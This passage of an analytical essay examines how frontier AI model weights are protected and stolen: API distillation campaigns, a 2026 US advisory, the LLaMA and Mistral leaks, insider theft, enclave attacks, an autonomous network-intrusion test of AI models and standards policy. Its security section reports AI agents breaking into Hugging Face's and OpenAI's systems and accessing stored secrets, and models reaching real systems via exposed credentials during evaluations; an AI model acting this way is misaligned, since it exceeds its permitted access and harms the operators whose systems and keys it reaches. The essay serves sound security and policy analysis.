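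Storage controls don't prevent distillation, because the attacker collects the answers that the model is sold to provide. The national security publication Lawfare, which treats distillation attacks as a form of model extraction, reported that in February 2026 Anthropic accused Chinese laboratories of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If each answer ran to 1,000 tokens, the answers would total about 64 gigabytes of text, less than half the size of the 140-gigabyte weight file in the earlier example. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, they would cost $160,000. A limit on outbound data that allows ordinary answers would also allow these.

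The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could get through in a few weeks. Google cited an attack on its Gemini model that used only 100,000 queries. Counts like these are a poor measure of how much ability anyone gained, because a few thousand well-chosen problems with full reasoning may teach a model more than a million casual chats.

### The September 2026 advisory

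The US government had taken up the complaint by April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports a warning from Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. Kratsios added that distillation can strip out the guardrails that keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking".

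The fullest official account is a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns, which the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published on 8 September. The agencies accuse six companies of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024.

| Company | When, according to the agencies | Some of the abilities it allegedly sought |
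|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Reasoning, legal work, writing, acting as an agent |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Software engineering, mathematics |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Software engineering, customer service |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Step-by-step reasoning, software engineering |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Coding, acting as an agent |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Step-by-step reasoning |

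The companies allegedly hid their location behind resellers, shared premium subscriptions among many staff, and spread requests over several providers so that none would see the pattern. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' model development. They also believe the Chinese government probably knew. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies present this as an inference and give no direct evidence that the state directed anything.

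Some details in the advisory don't fit together. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, and they date R1 to early 2025. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek later updated both of its models, which could explain why newer American models are on the list, but not how DeepSeek used them by mid-2025. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI lets anyone download. These slips don't refute the general accusation, which several of the affected companies had also made, but they suggest that readers should be careful about relying on any single item in the lists.

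Beijing rejected the US claims of "malicious" distillation. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) quotes the foreign ministry attributing China's progress to self-reliance, and reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acts against Chinese companies.

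Moonshot had already answered an earlier version of the accusation, which Kratsios made in July about its Kimi K3 model. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that an employee joked that Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days, since Anthropic's Fable 5 went public on 1 July and K3 followed on 15 July. The timing is a good argument against the claim that most of K3's abilities came from Fable 5. It is a weaker argument against the narrower claim that Moonshot used some Fable 5 answers in a last round of training, which takes much less time than building the model. According to SecureWorld's summary of the advisory, MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, so the agencies evidently think these companies can move fast.

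*Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026), a Chinese news report, says that a Moonshot executive denies K3 is a distilled copy and attributes its performance to changes in the model's architecture and training method. It also reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI, a competitor and no supporter of the model, concedes that distillation alone could not explain how good K3 is. His concession is hard to reconcile with the agencies' description of weights as the "critical core".

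The experts Shen cites also object to the word "theft", because nobody holds copyright in a model's output. The agencies base much of their case on breaches of the American companies' terms of use. Whether the copying works matters more to a developer deciding what to defend than whether it counts as theft.

### What the agencies want providers to do

The advisory's three immediate recommendations concern the interface through which customers use a model. The NSA, CISA and FBI want American AI companies to detect suspicious prompts, accounts and usage, such as a new account that immediately uses its maximum allowance. They also want companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. Finally, they want model providers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare what they see, since a campaign spread over several services may look harmless to each.

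Altering answers is the most contentious of these. The options SecureWorld lists include shallower reasoning, different but correct reasoning, and changes of style. The provider is not supposed to tell the suspected account holder, because a distiller who knew would switch accounts, but the agencies want providers to inform safety researchers and outside evaluators.

Some honest customers would also get worse answers. Suppose a provider has ten million accounts, 24,000 of them fraudulent accounts used for distillation, and a detector that catches 90 percent of those while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest. It would flag about 21,600 fraudulent accounts and almost 100,000 honest ones, so more than four in five of the accounts that received worse answers would belong to honest customers. A real provider could improve on that by requiring several signs of distillation before flagging an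 account, but it would still have to decide how many paying customers it is willing to give worse answers without telling them.

The companies that would share intelligence compete with each other, and SecureWorld points out that the agencies don't specify who would convene them or what legal protection they would have.

The three US agencies wrote the advisory. They call for sharing information with allied nations, but no British, Canadian, Australian or New Zealand agency endorsed the accusations or the advice, so it is not a Five Eyes position. The advisory also doesn't address the readers of the 2024 deployment sheet. When a contractor runs a licensed model on its own servers, the developer normally can't see the queries or look for patterns in them. An intruder with a staff login could distil the model through the contractor's interface, and only the contractor would be able to notice.

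### How long secrecy lasts

The argument made by people who favour open models doesn't depend on any of this. They argue that keeping weights secret protects an advantage only for a time, and K3 is a good example. 李 reports that in July it took first place in Frontend Code Arena, which ranks models on programming the parts of a website that users see. No open model had beaten the closed ones there before. The ranking covers only one kind of programming, and open models may be further behind at other things.

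The benefit of keeping weights secret depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Suppose, for illustration, that open models trail the best closed ones by three months in general ability and by six in cybersecurity. If a deployer guards a closed model that was the best available nine months ago, open models caught up with it six months ago in general ability and three months ago in cybersecurity. A thief who wanted those abilities could download an open model instead. RAND's higher security levels would be excessive for that deployer's copy, unless the deployer had trained it further on something confidential.

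Releasing weights openly also has benefits. An organisation can run an open-weight model without sending its data to a vendor, and the vendor can't withdraw it. Chan reports that Chinese open models are gaining American users, some of whom see them as more efficient and affordable. Open weights also help security research. Carlini and colleagues could confirm that their attack worked by comparing its results with the public weights of GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA.

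Publishing weights also has drawbacks, because a developer can't take them back and anyone can train a downloaded model to drop its refusals. 李 reports that Ball objected to K3 on commercial grounds, arguing that open weights reduce the returns on frontier models and so slow progress. Critics of the AI race might see that slowdown as a benefit of open weights.

The argument from openness may also depend on distillation, though the two seem unrelated. If open-weight developers stay close behind because they learn from closed models' answers, better defences at the interface would widen the gap, and keeping weights secret would delay others for longer. If Ball and Moonshot are right that K3 needed much more than distillation, the gap would stay short whatever American providers did. Nobody outside these companies has the training records needed to tell which is true.

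### What a thief still gains

The strongest reply to both arguments is that neither distillation nor waiting gives anyone the actual model. A distilled model learns only from answers to the questions its maker thought to ask. Its maker must also first train a capable model, which in K3's case had 2.8 trillion parameters. A thief who copies a weight file skips this work and gets abilities the developer may never have advertised. The thief can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, or study it to find inputs that make the original misbehave.

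Unreleased models weaken the case further. Outsiders can't distil a model that has no public interface, and an open model that matches a developer's best product may still be well behind what the developer uses internally. If a developer's best internal model is four months ahead of its best product, and open models trail the product by three months, stealing the internal weights would put the thief seven months ahead of anything available for download. The draft SL5 standard predicts that developers will find some models more valuable for internal research than for sale, and for those models the weight file is almost the only thing worth stealing.

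Even a lead of a few months can matter. In cybersecurity, defenders can use a new model to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything as good. If a thief takes the weights in the first week, defenders lose that head start, even though a comparable open model would have arrived later.

The two criticisms together imply that a frontier developer needs to guard both its weight files and its interface, because closing one route makes the other more attractive to attackers. But a deployer with an ordinary, ageing model can do less to keep its weights secret than a literal reading of "aggressively isolate" would suggest.

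Integrity matters as much for open-weight models as for any other. A signature shows who released a file, but not what data the model was trained on. In the 2025 data sheet, the NSA and its partners therefore want developers of foundation models to vouch for their data sources and certify that the training data contained nothing known to be compromised. They advise customers to be cautious about any model without such assurances. Open-weight developers often publish the weights but not the training data, so a customer may be able to inspect every weight and still lack the assurance the agencies recommend.

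The September advisory makes that assurance harder to give. If American providers quietly weaken their answers to suspected distillers, and some open-weight models are trained on those answers, the weaker reasoning will end up in models that American hospitals and companies download. SecureWorld's list includes nothing as bad as planted errors, but a customer has no way to tell how much of an open model's training data came from a provider that was deliberately weakening its answers.

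## Do the recommended controls stop capable attackers?

RAND thinks ordinary security won't stop a determined state from stealing frontier weights. The public evidence consists of two leaked models, a few insider cases, laboratory attacks on chips and, since December 2026, a test of AI models against a well-built network. None of these tested the agencies' full set of controls against a foreign intelligence service, so each covers only part of the argument.

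### Two models that escaped through their recipients

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights. Meta sent the weights only to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove the files, but by then copies had spread too widely to remove.

The leak came almost nine months before the 2023 guidelines, and applying the agencies' later advice to Meta's own servers would have done little to prevent it. A two-person rule and a key in an HSM protect a file from unauthorised people, but Meta deliberately gave each approved researcher a usable copy. Every recipient would have needed the same controls. If 500 recipients each independently had a 99.5 percent chance of keeping the file secret, the chance that all of them would do so is about 8 percent.

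Keeping the weights on Meta's servers and letting researchers send queries would probably have prevented the leak. It would also have defeated much of the purpose of sharing the model, because researchers wanted to look inside it and retrain it. The leak isn't evidence of how well Meta guarded its own storage, since nobody is known to have attacked that storage.

The second model came from Mistral, a French developer. In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded it as miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed within days that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. The file was a compressed, watermarked version of an old model that Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2.

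That customer was much like the organizations the 2024 deployment sheet was written for, though the sheet came out eleven weeks later. The recommended controls probably would have helped in this case. If the customer had kept the file in a vault and required a second person to approve each access, the employee would have needed an accomplice or a way around the vault. Compression made the copying harder to notice, because a 70-billion-weight model at four bits per weight is only about 35 gigabytes.

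The 2024 sheet from the NSA and its partners doesn't mention watermarks, which are hidden marks that can help a developer trace a copy. A watermark may deter a leaker who knows about it, but it can't undo the leak. Mensch also said that Mistral had distributed the model quite openly, so the customer may have had little reason to guard it. A customer holding a frontier model under a strict contract might guard it better.

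### The engineer who copied Google's secrets

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took documents rather than weights. According to prosecutors, he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account over about a year, starting in May 2022. The files were about Google's AI chips and the software that runs its computing clusters. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

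According to the indictment, Ding pasted text from Google's files into the notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. Google found the early uploads only in December 2023, about 19 months after they began. It had searched his network history after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up.

The logs the agencies recommend were therefore useful only once somebody had a reason to read them. Behaviour analytics might have raised an alarm earlier, though copying a few files at a time can look like ordinary work. Location checks would have been less reliable. Prosecutors say another employee scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while he was in China, so a check that relied on badge records would have placed him in the office.

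A weight file would have been harder to steal this way, because 140 gigabytes is too much to paste into a notes application. The case shows that a large, security-conscious company can miss an insider's theft for more than a year, but not whether Google's controls on weights, which may be much stricter, would have failed too.

### No public theft of frontier weights

As of early December 2026, no developer or government had publicly confirmed that an intruder or spy had copied a frontier model's weights from a company's systems. The best-known accusations from 2025 and 2026 concern other conduct. In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer for allegedly taking confidential files about its Grok models. The US charges against six Chinese companies, which eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) summarises, concern copying models through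 queries.

That silence is weak evidence that no theft has happened. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks became known because the leakers published the models, but a state that wants an advantage would keep its copy secret. The victim may not notice the theft, or may not disclose it. In July 2024, the New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal discussion forum in early 2023, and that OpenAI had told its staff but not the public. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built its models.

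The lack of publicly reported weight thefts is weak evidence that none have happened. Suppose each theft has a 20 percent chance of becoming public within two years. If three thefts had happened, there would be a 51 percent chance that none became public in that time. The 20 percent is a guess, but only a much higher figure would make the lack of reports reassuring.

Intruders have come close enough to show that the risk is real. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers and also got into OpenAI's systems, where they accessed hundreds of stored secrets. Such secrets are typically passwords and access keys, and an intruder with the right one doesn't need to break any encryption. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reports that models from four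 developers reached real-world systems during security evaluations that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

### Weights in memory

Encryption at rest stops protecting the weights once a server loads the model, because they stay unencrypted in memory while the service runs.

Confidential computing is the industry's name for closing this gap with secure enclaves, which the NSA and its partners recommend in the 2025 data sheet. For weights, it works roughly like this:

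1. The server starts, and its processor computes a hash of the software it has loaded into the enclave.
2. The processor signs that hash with a secret key tied to the chip. The signed report is called an attestation.
3. The owner of the weights checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the software it has approved.
4. If both are right, the owner sends the decryption key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.
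5. The enclave decrypts the weights and runs the model, while the hardware stops everyone else on the machine, including its administrators, from reading them.

The AI chip needs its own protection. Nvidia introduced this with its H100, which produces a separate attestation and exchanges only encrypted data with the server's main processor. The H100's memory is not encrypted. Nvidia relies instead on the memory being sealed in the same package as the chip, where it is hard to tap.

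This arrangement could have prevented the Mistral leak. If Mistral had released the key only to an enclave running approved software, the customer's staff could have used the model without being able to copy it. But if a flaw in the approved software lets a user read memory, the hardware will not stop an intruder from exploiting it, because the intruder is already inside the enclave.

### What TEE.fail showed

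Enclaves also depend on nobody tampering with the hardware. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a company called Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on enclaves in current Intel and AMD servers. (TEE stands for trusted execution environment, a more general name for an enclave.)

The researchers spent less than $1,000 on a device that sits between the processor and its memory and records the traffic between them. The traffic is encrypted, but these processors encrypt the same data at the same address the same way every time. The researchers used these repetitions to recover secrets from inside the enclave, including keys that sign attestations.

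With such a key, an attacker can forge the report in the second step above. The owner sees a valid signature and the expected hash, so sends the decryption key to a machine with no working enclave. The researchers showed that this also undermines Nvidia's protection for AI chips, which depends on a genuine report from the main processor.

An attacker needs to open the server, fit the device and have administrator rights on the machine. A hacker working purely from abroad couldn't do this, but a bribed technician, a hosting company under pressure from its government, or a dishonest customer could. Developers would worry about these people when sending weights to somebody else's building, so the attack weakens enclaves most in the situation where developers have the greatest need for them.

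Intel and AMD replied that their enclaves are not meant to resist physical attacks. The cost of such attacks is unlikely to deter anyone. That September, another group had used about $50 of parts to show a related attack on servers with older memory.

The agencies' 2025 data sheet, published five months before TEE.fail, presents enclaves without this caveat. Locked racks, cameras and a rule that nobody works on a server alone would make the attack much harder. The 2024 sheet applies the two-person rule to access to the weights, and a deployer would have to extend it to the machines. Nobody has publicly reported a theft of weights by this method, and a laboratory demonstration can't show how often someone could fit such a device in a guarded data centre without being caught.

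### AI models against a hardened network

Most of the agencies' advice is meant to stop attackers before they get near the memory chips. On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute, a UK government research body, published a test of how well a carefully designed network resists AI models that work without human help. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* describes a simulated company network with stronger security than the institute's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in.

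The institute took five months to build Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 runs that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
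| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model succeeded in all twelve runs, so its true success rate on this network is unlikely to be below about 78 percent.

The conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching, that a setup error gave the model a head start, and that its cyber safeguards were off. The result therefore doesn't show that a customer of the public version could break into a real company.

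The missing safeguards matter less when judging the consequences of a theft, because a thief who has the weights can run the model without safeguards.

#### What the test implies for isolation

The Zero Energy network was carefully planned, as the restricted zone that the agencies suggest for storing weights would be. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the network's designers modelled the threats and had the security design reviewed. The models still found unintended routes. Deployers should therefore be wary of assuming that a zone is safe because experts approved its layout.

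The test can't show whether a weight store that followed all the agencies' advice would have been breached. It is unclear from the published summaries whether the network had a two-person rule, keys in an HSM or anything resembling the Canadian highly restricted zone. Attacking a network with no outside connection, as the draft SL5 standard proposes, is a different problem because the attacker first needs a way to reach it.

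Low cost also makes a low success rate less reassuring for a deployer. At $168 per attempt, $10,000 buys 59 attempts, and very few human teams could afford to try that often. If each attempt had a 5 percent chance of succeeding against a better-isolated network, the attempts were independent and nobody reacted, the chance of at least one success would be about 95 percent.

#### What it implies for monitoring

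Each failed attempt also gives the defender a chance to notice the attack. In the 2024 sheet, the NSA and its partners advise deployers to assume that a breach "is inevitable or has already occurred", and to be able to find and contain it quickly. Zero Energy had nobody to find or contain a breach, so it provides little evidence about the part of the agencies' advice that might matter most. An AI model that spends 15 hours probing a network may well be noisy enough for an alert team to catch.

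The speed leaves a team that works office hours little time to respond. Suppose an intruder enters at six on Friday evening and reaches the 140-gigabyte weight file in the median time of 15.4 hours. With outbound traffic limited to ten megabits per second, the copy finishes at about half past four on Sunday afternoon. If the intruder matches the fastest run and takes a 35-gigabyte compressed version, it finishes by about seven on Saturday morning. Without the limit, copying either file takes minutes.

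Automation could help, and in the 2024 sheet the agencies suggest automating detection and response. They also want a person in the loop when a deployer uses AI for this, which is sensible but slower. Martin reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, thinks defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A deployer might reasonably let software cut the weight store's outbound connections at once and leave a person to decide when to restore them, because wrongly cutting off a storage system for an hour does much less harm than losing the weights.

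#### Attacks outside the laboratory

Real attacks in late 2026 were mostly less impressive. The NCSC said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, but that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Earlier in November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, similarly blamed vulnerabilities that organisations have tolerated "for far too long" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

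This is good evidence for the ordinary parts of the agencies' advice. Patching, phishing-resistant login and fewer open connections would stop many of these attacks, and a deployer that neglects them gains little from an expensive vault. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC again told organisations to expose less to the internet, and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. But the NCSC only hears about attacks that somebody noticed, so those attacks are a poor guide to what a patient intelligence service can do.

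### Weaknesses in today's cryptography

Encryption, signatures and secure connections all assume that the underlying mathematics is sound. Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026 that each company, working on its own, had discovered flaws in certain encryption methods used online during tests of models it had not yet released. These flaws lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed, and a software update that keeps the same algorithm would not remove them.

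The companies named no algorithm and are withholding their methods. They say the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both now plan to move to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

The NSA had already told owners of national security systems, who are among the main readers of the 2024 sheet, to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the call came shortly before a 1 January deadline in the agency's programme for new algorithms. British officials confirmed that the discovery affects cryptography now in use but saw no immediate threat, according to a report quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026).

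Tsai also quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who said his company had been briefed. Prince advises people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. These are two common families of algorithms for agreeing on keys and signing data. His advice is a reasonable precaution, but it does not identify the broken algorithm. The companies' statement does not show whether AES-256, the cipher the agencies recommend for stored data, is affected.

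#### The advice on secure connections

In the 2024 sheet, the NSA and its partners recommend the latest version of TLS for data in transit. That advice is now incomplete, because the current version lets two machines agree on an encryption key using either an older method or a post-quantum one. A deployer can follow this advice and still use the older method every time it transfers weights.

The 2025 data sheet has a similar gap. The NSA and its partners suggest TLS "with AES-256 or post-quantum encryption", as if the two were alternatives. AES-256 encrypts the data, while TLS needs a post-quantum method to protect the key agreement. A deployer that wants protection against a weakness in older key-agreement methods needs a post-quantum one as well as a strong cipher.

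#### The advice on signatures

The agencies' 2025 advice on signatures has held up better. The two quantum-resistant standards they recommend for signing training datasets are among those the companies say are unaffected. The agencies had future quantum computers in mind, but the advice also guards against a mathematical weakness that an AI model finds in the older algorithms today.

Those recommendations don't mention weights, so a developer that follows them literally might sign its data with a new algorithm and its models with an old one. If the old one proved weak, an attacker could alter a weight file and forge the developer's signature. The altered file would pass the customer's check from the 2023 guidelines, and the customer would load it. Signing the weights again with a post-quantum algorithm would prevent this attack, as long as customers stop accepting the old signature.

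Changing the algorithm can't protect what a deployer has already sent. The NSA advisory that Tsai quotes warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. If a contractor received its weights over a connection that used an affected method, and somebody recorded the transfer, re-encrypting the stored file won't protect the recorded copy. The contractor can only work out which weights were sent that way and how long they need to stay secret.

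## Does voluntary guidance change what organisations do?

The joint documents are voluntary, so even the best control protects only the organisations that choose to install it. There is still a good case for such advice, and parts of it now appear in standards, though often in reduced form.

### The case for voluntary advice

The agencies can issue advice quickly because they need only each other's agreement, not a legislature's. In 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed California's first attempt at a law on frontier models (MultiState, 2025). He signed its successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, 22 months after the 2023 guidelines came out.

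Countries can also agree on advice more easily than on binding rules. Agencies from 18 countries backed the 2023 guidelines. A treaty that imposed duties on companies would have required agreement on who must comply, who inspects them and how large the fines are. The agencies didn't have to settle any of this, so their agreement shows a shared view of good practice but not that any of them would have enforced it.

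The same guidance can serve organisations of different sizes. The NCSC and its partners say that not every guideline will apply directly to every organisation, and that readers should consider the advice alongside their own uses of AI and the threats they face. For example, a law firm with one small model can check the file's hash, secure its logins and skip much of the rest.

Most organisations can also build on what they already do. The agencies aligned the 2023 guidelines with NIST's framework for secure software development, so a company that already signs its software releases can extend the same process to weight files. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* that the practices in the 2025 data sheet are not specific to AI. That makes them easier to adopt, but it is why they include so little about weights.

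Finally, agencies can revise advice as attacks change, without waiting for a vote. But so far they have mostly published new documents and left readers to work out how these fit with the old ones. Laws can also go out of date, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the text of SB 53 acknowledges this risk.

### What nobody has to do

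Under the joint documents, no organisation has to report a theft of weights or let an outsider test its defences.

Voluntary advice also does little to reward the companies that follow it. Suppose two contractors bid for the same contract to run a model. One spends $2 million a year on isolated storage, a second approver for every access and weekend security staff, and raises its price to cover this. The other makes a few cheap changes and says it also follows the NSA's guidance, which the loose wording of the 2024 deployment sheet arguably allows. If the customer can't tell whose security is better, the cheaper bid wins, and the careful contractor has a reason to cut its security budget before the next bid.

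Customers can fix this by demanding evidence, but they need a standard precise enough for an auditor to check, and the agencies didn't write one. Under mandatory rules, a company may put its effort into passing the audit rather than into security, but at least somebody has to check.

### From guidelines to a British code

The 2023 guidelines have had their clearest influence in Britain. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published on 31 January 2025, builds on them and sets out 13 principles. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, but it defines a requirement as one "for the voluntary Code". National Law Review's *UK Publishes AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Implementation Guide* explains that a business that chooses to comply must meet the required provisions.

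The table compares the code with the joint documents on the points that matter most for weights.

| Subject | Joint documents | UK code |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping weights secret | 2024: privileged users, encryption, keys in an HSM, isolated storage | Developers "shall put proportionate protections in place" if weights could be confidential |
| Checking a file | 2023: hashes or signatures, including for checkpoints | Developers shall release hashes for model components they share |
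| Knowing where copies are | 2023: organisations know where their assets are | Developers and operators shall keep a comprehensive inventory |
| Attacks through queries | 2023: controls on the query interface | Developers shall apply controls, such as limits on the rate of queries |
| Outside testing | 2024: outside experts before launch | Developers and operators should use independent testers |

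The code is worded more firmly, but its controls are less specific. It mentions weights only in the provision in the table's first row, and it lets developers decide what counts as proportionate. It does not call for a two-person rule or hardware security modules. It requires only hashes, while the 2023 guidelines also offered signatures, a stronger option.

The code's only provision that mentions weights applies to developers, which the code defines as anyone who creates or adapts a model or system. A contractor that runs a licensed model unchanged is a "system operator", so the provision doesn't cover it, though it must still secure its assets and review who has access to its models. If the contractor trains the model further on its own documents, it becomes a developer and the provision applies.

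The government also published a guide with worked examples, Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*. For a company that offers a large language model to customers, Sotiropoulos suggests keeping the weights in isolated storage in a separate enclave, and cites the 2024 deployment sheet as the source. The NSA and its partners wrote that advice for organisations that run other people's models, but Sotiropoulos applies it to a developer.

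Other examples in the guide are more modest, such as a mid-sized company that gets alerts when anyone accesses the weights of its fraud detection model. All of these are suggestions, and an organisation can meet the code in other ways. The guide also does not explain how to verify compliance.

The code's history supports one argument for voluntary advice, which is that it can be updated quickly. After a consultation in 2024, the UK government added a principle on what to do with data and models when a system changes hands or shuts down. It also had the guide written, particularly for small and medium-sized firms. Both changes took less than a year.

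### The European standard

The code then went to ETSI, a European standards body, which turned it first into a technical specification and then into a European Standard, EN 304 223. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) says that standards bodies from more than 30 European countries took part in the consultation. The standard repeats the code's sentence about weights word for word, including the word "proportionate".

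ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025. According to the front matter of *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026), national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting national standard. Those deadlines bind the standards bodies, but a company in Slovenia or France can still ignore the standard unless a law or contract requires it to comply.

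The standard grew out of the joint guidance and lists the 2023 guidelines among its informative references, which readers may find useful but don't have to follow. It doesn't list the 2024 deployment sheet, the most useful of the joint documents on protecting weights.

Contracts are probably the quickest way to make the standard binding. The AI Standards Hub, a British initiative, expects organisations to refer to it in purchasing rules and supplier requirements, and to use it to produce audit evidence. A hospital can write "complies with EN 304 223" into a tender much more easily than it can turn 11 pages of NSA advice into contract terms. But that wording would commit the supplier only to proportionate protection, so the hospital might still want to specify the controls.

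Auditors also need to know what to test. ETSI planned a separate document on assessing conformity, which techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* described as still in development in January 2026. Without such a document, two auditors could disagree about whether the same unencrypted backup meets the standard.

The standard might also gain force through the EU's AI Act. ETSI says the standard is positioned to support the Act's cyber security provisions, particularly for high-risk systems. But under the Act, following a standard creates a presumption of compliance only once the European Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, and ETSI doesn't claim that this has happened.

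In June 2026, two and a half years after the 2023 guidelines, ETSI (2026) added a specification for the computing platforms that train and run models. This comes closer to addressing the hardest part of protecting weights, because those machines hold them unencrypted.

### "Reasonable" security in American law

Guidance can affect a company's legal position even if no law mentions it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA, UK NCSC, and 17 Other Countries Issue Landmark Joint Guidelines* explains that many American state and federal laws require "reasonable" or "appropriate" security without defining those terms, and that their meaning for AI systems is largely open. A regulator looking for a baseline might turn to the 2023 guidelines, so the firm advises developers to compare their practices with them.

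For example, suppose a company trains a model on patient records, stores the weights on a server that most of its staff can read, and then loses the weights. A regulator could argue that agencies from 18 countries had recommended access controls for models, that these were cheap, and that leaving them out was unreasonable. The company could reply that the guidelines are voluntary and that the agencies say not every guideline applies to everyone. A court would have to decide, and the law firm cites no case in which a court has done so.

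The argument is weaker for weights that reveal no personal information. Many of the laws that require reasonable security protect consumers' data, and a model trained on public text may contain little of it.

Trade secret law may give developers a stronger incentive to follow the guidance. Under the US federal statute, information counts as a trade secret only if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. A developer that sues someone for taking its weights should expect the defence to question those measures, and having ignored its own government's published advice on storing weights could weaken its case. The vague wording helps the company here too, because "as feasible" is easy to satisfy.

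### Two sets of rules for frontier developers

California and the European Union have both gone further than advice, but only for the companies that build the most capable models.

| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice, safety and security chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Large frontier developers, with annual revenue over $500 million | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk that sign the code |
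| Duty on weights | Describe how they secure unreleased weights | Set a security goal and protect unreleased weights well enough to meet it |
| Status | Binding law | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law |
| Basis for the controls | National and international standards, none specified | Named attackers, an approach similar to RAND's |

#### California

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework that covers, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers. Mayer Brown (2025) notes that these include transfers by insiders. The developer must also describe how it uses national and international standards and industry best practice, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law doesn't specify which standards, so a developer could cite the joint documents, RAND's security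 levels or neither.

SB 53 sets no minimum level of protection, so a developer could comply by writing that it defends its weights only against criminals. But it must then follow its own framework or risk a civil penalty. The law therefore makes a company's voluntary promise enforceable, which the joint documents can't do.

The penalty is small for companies of this size. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million before the bill passed, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million and 0.002 percent for one that takes in $50 billion. The embarrassment of a public case might matter more than the fine.

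The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but the theft of a frontier model's weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights and quietly used them for research, the developer wouldn't have to report it under this definition.

Outsiders may not learn much from the published frameworks either. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that developers may redact them to protect trade secrets, cyber security and national security. Some redaction is sensible, but it means the public has to take the most important details on trust.

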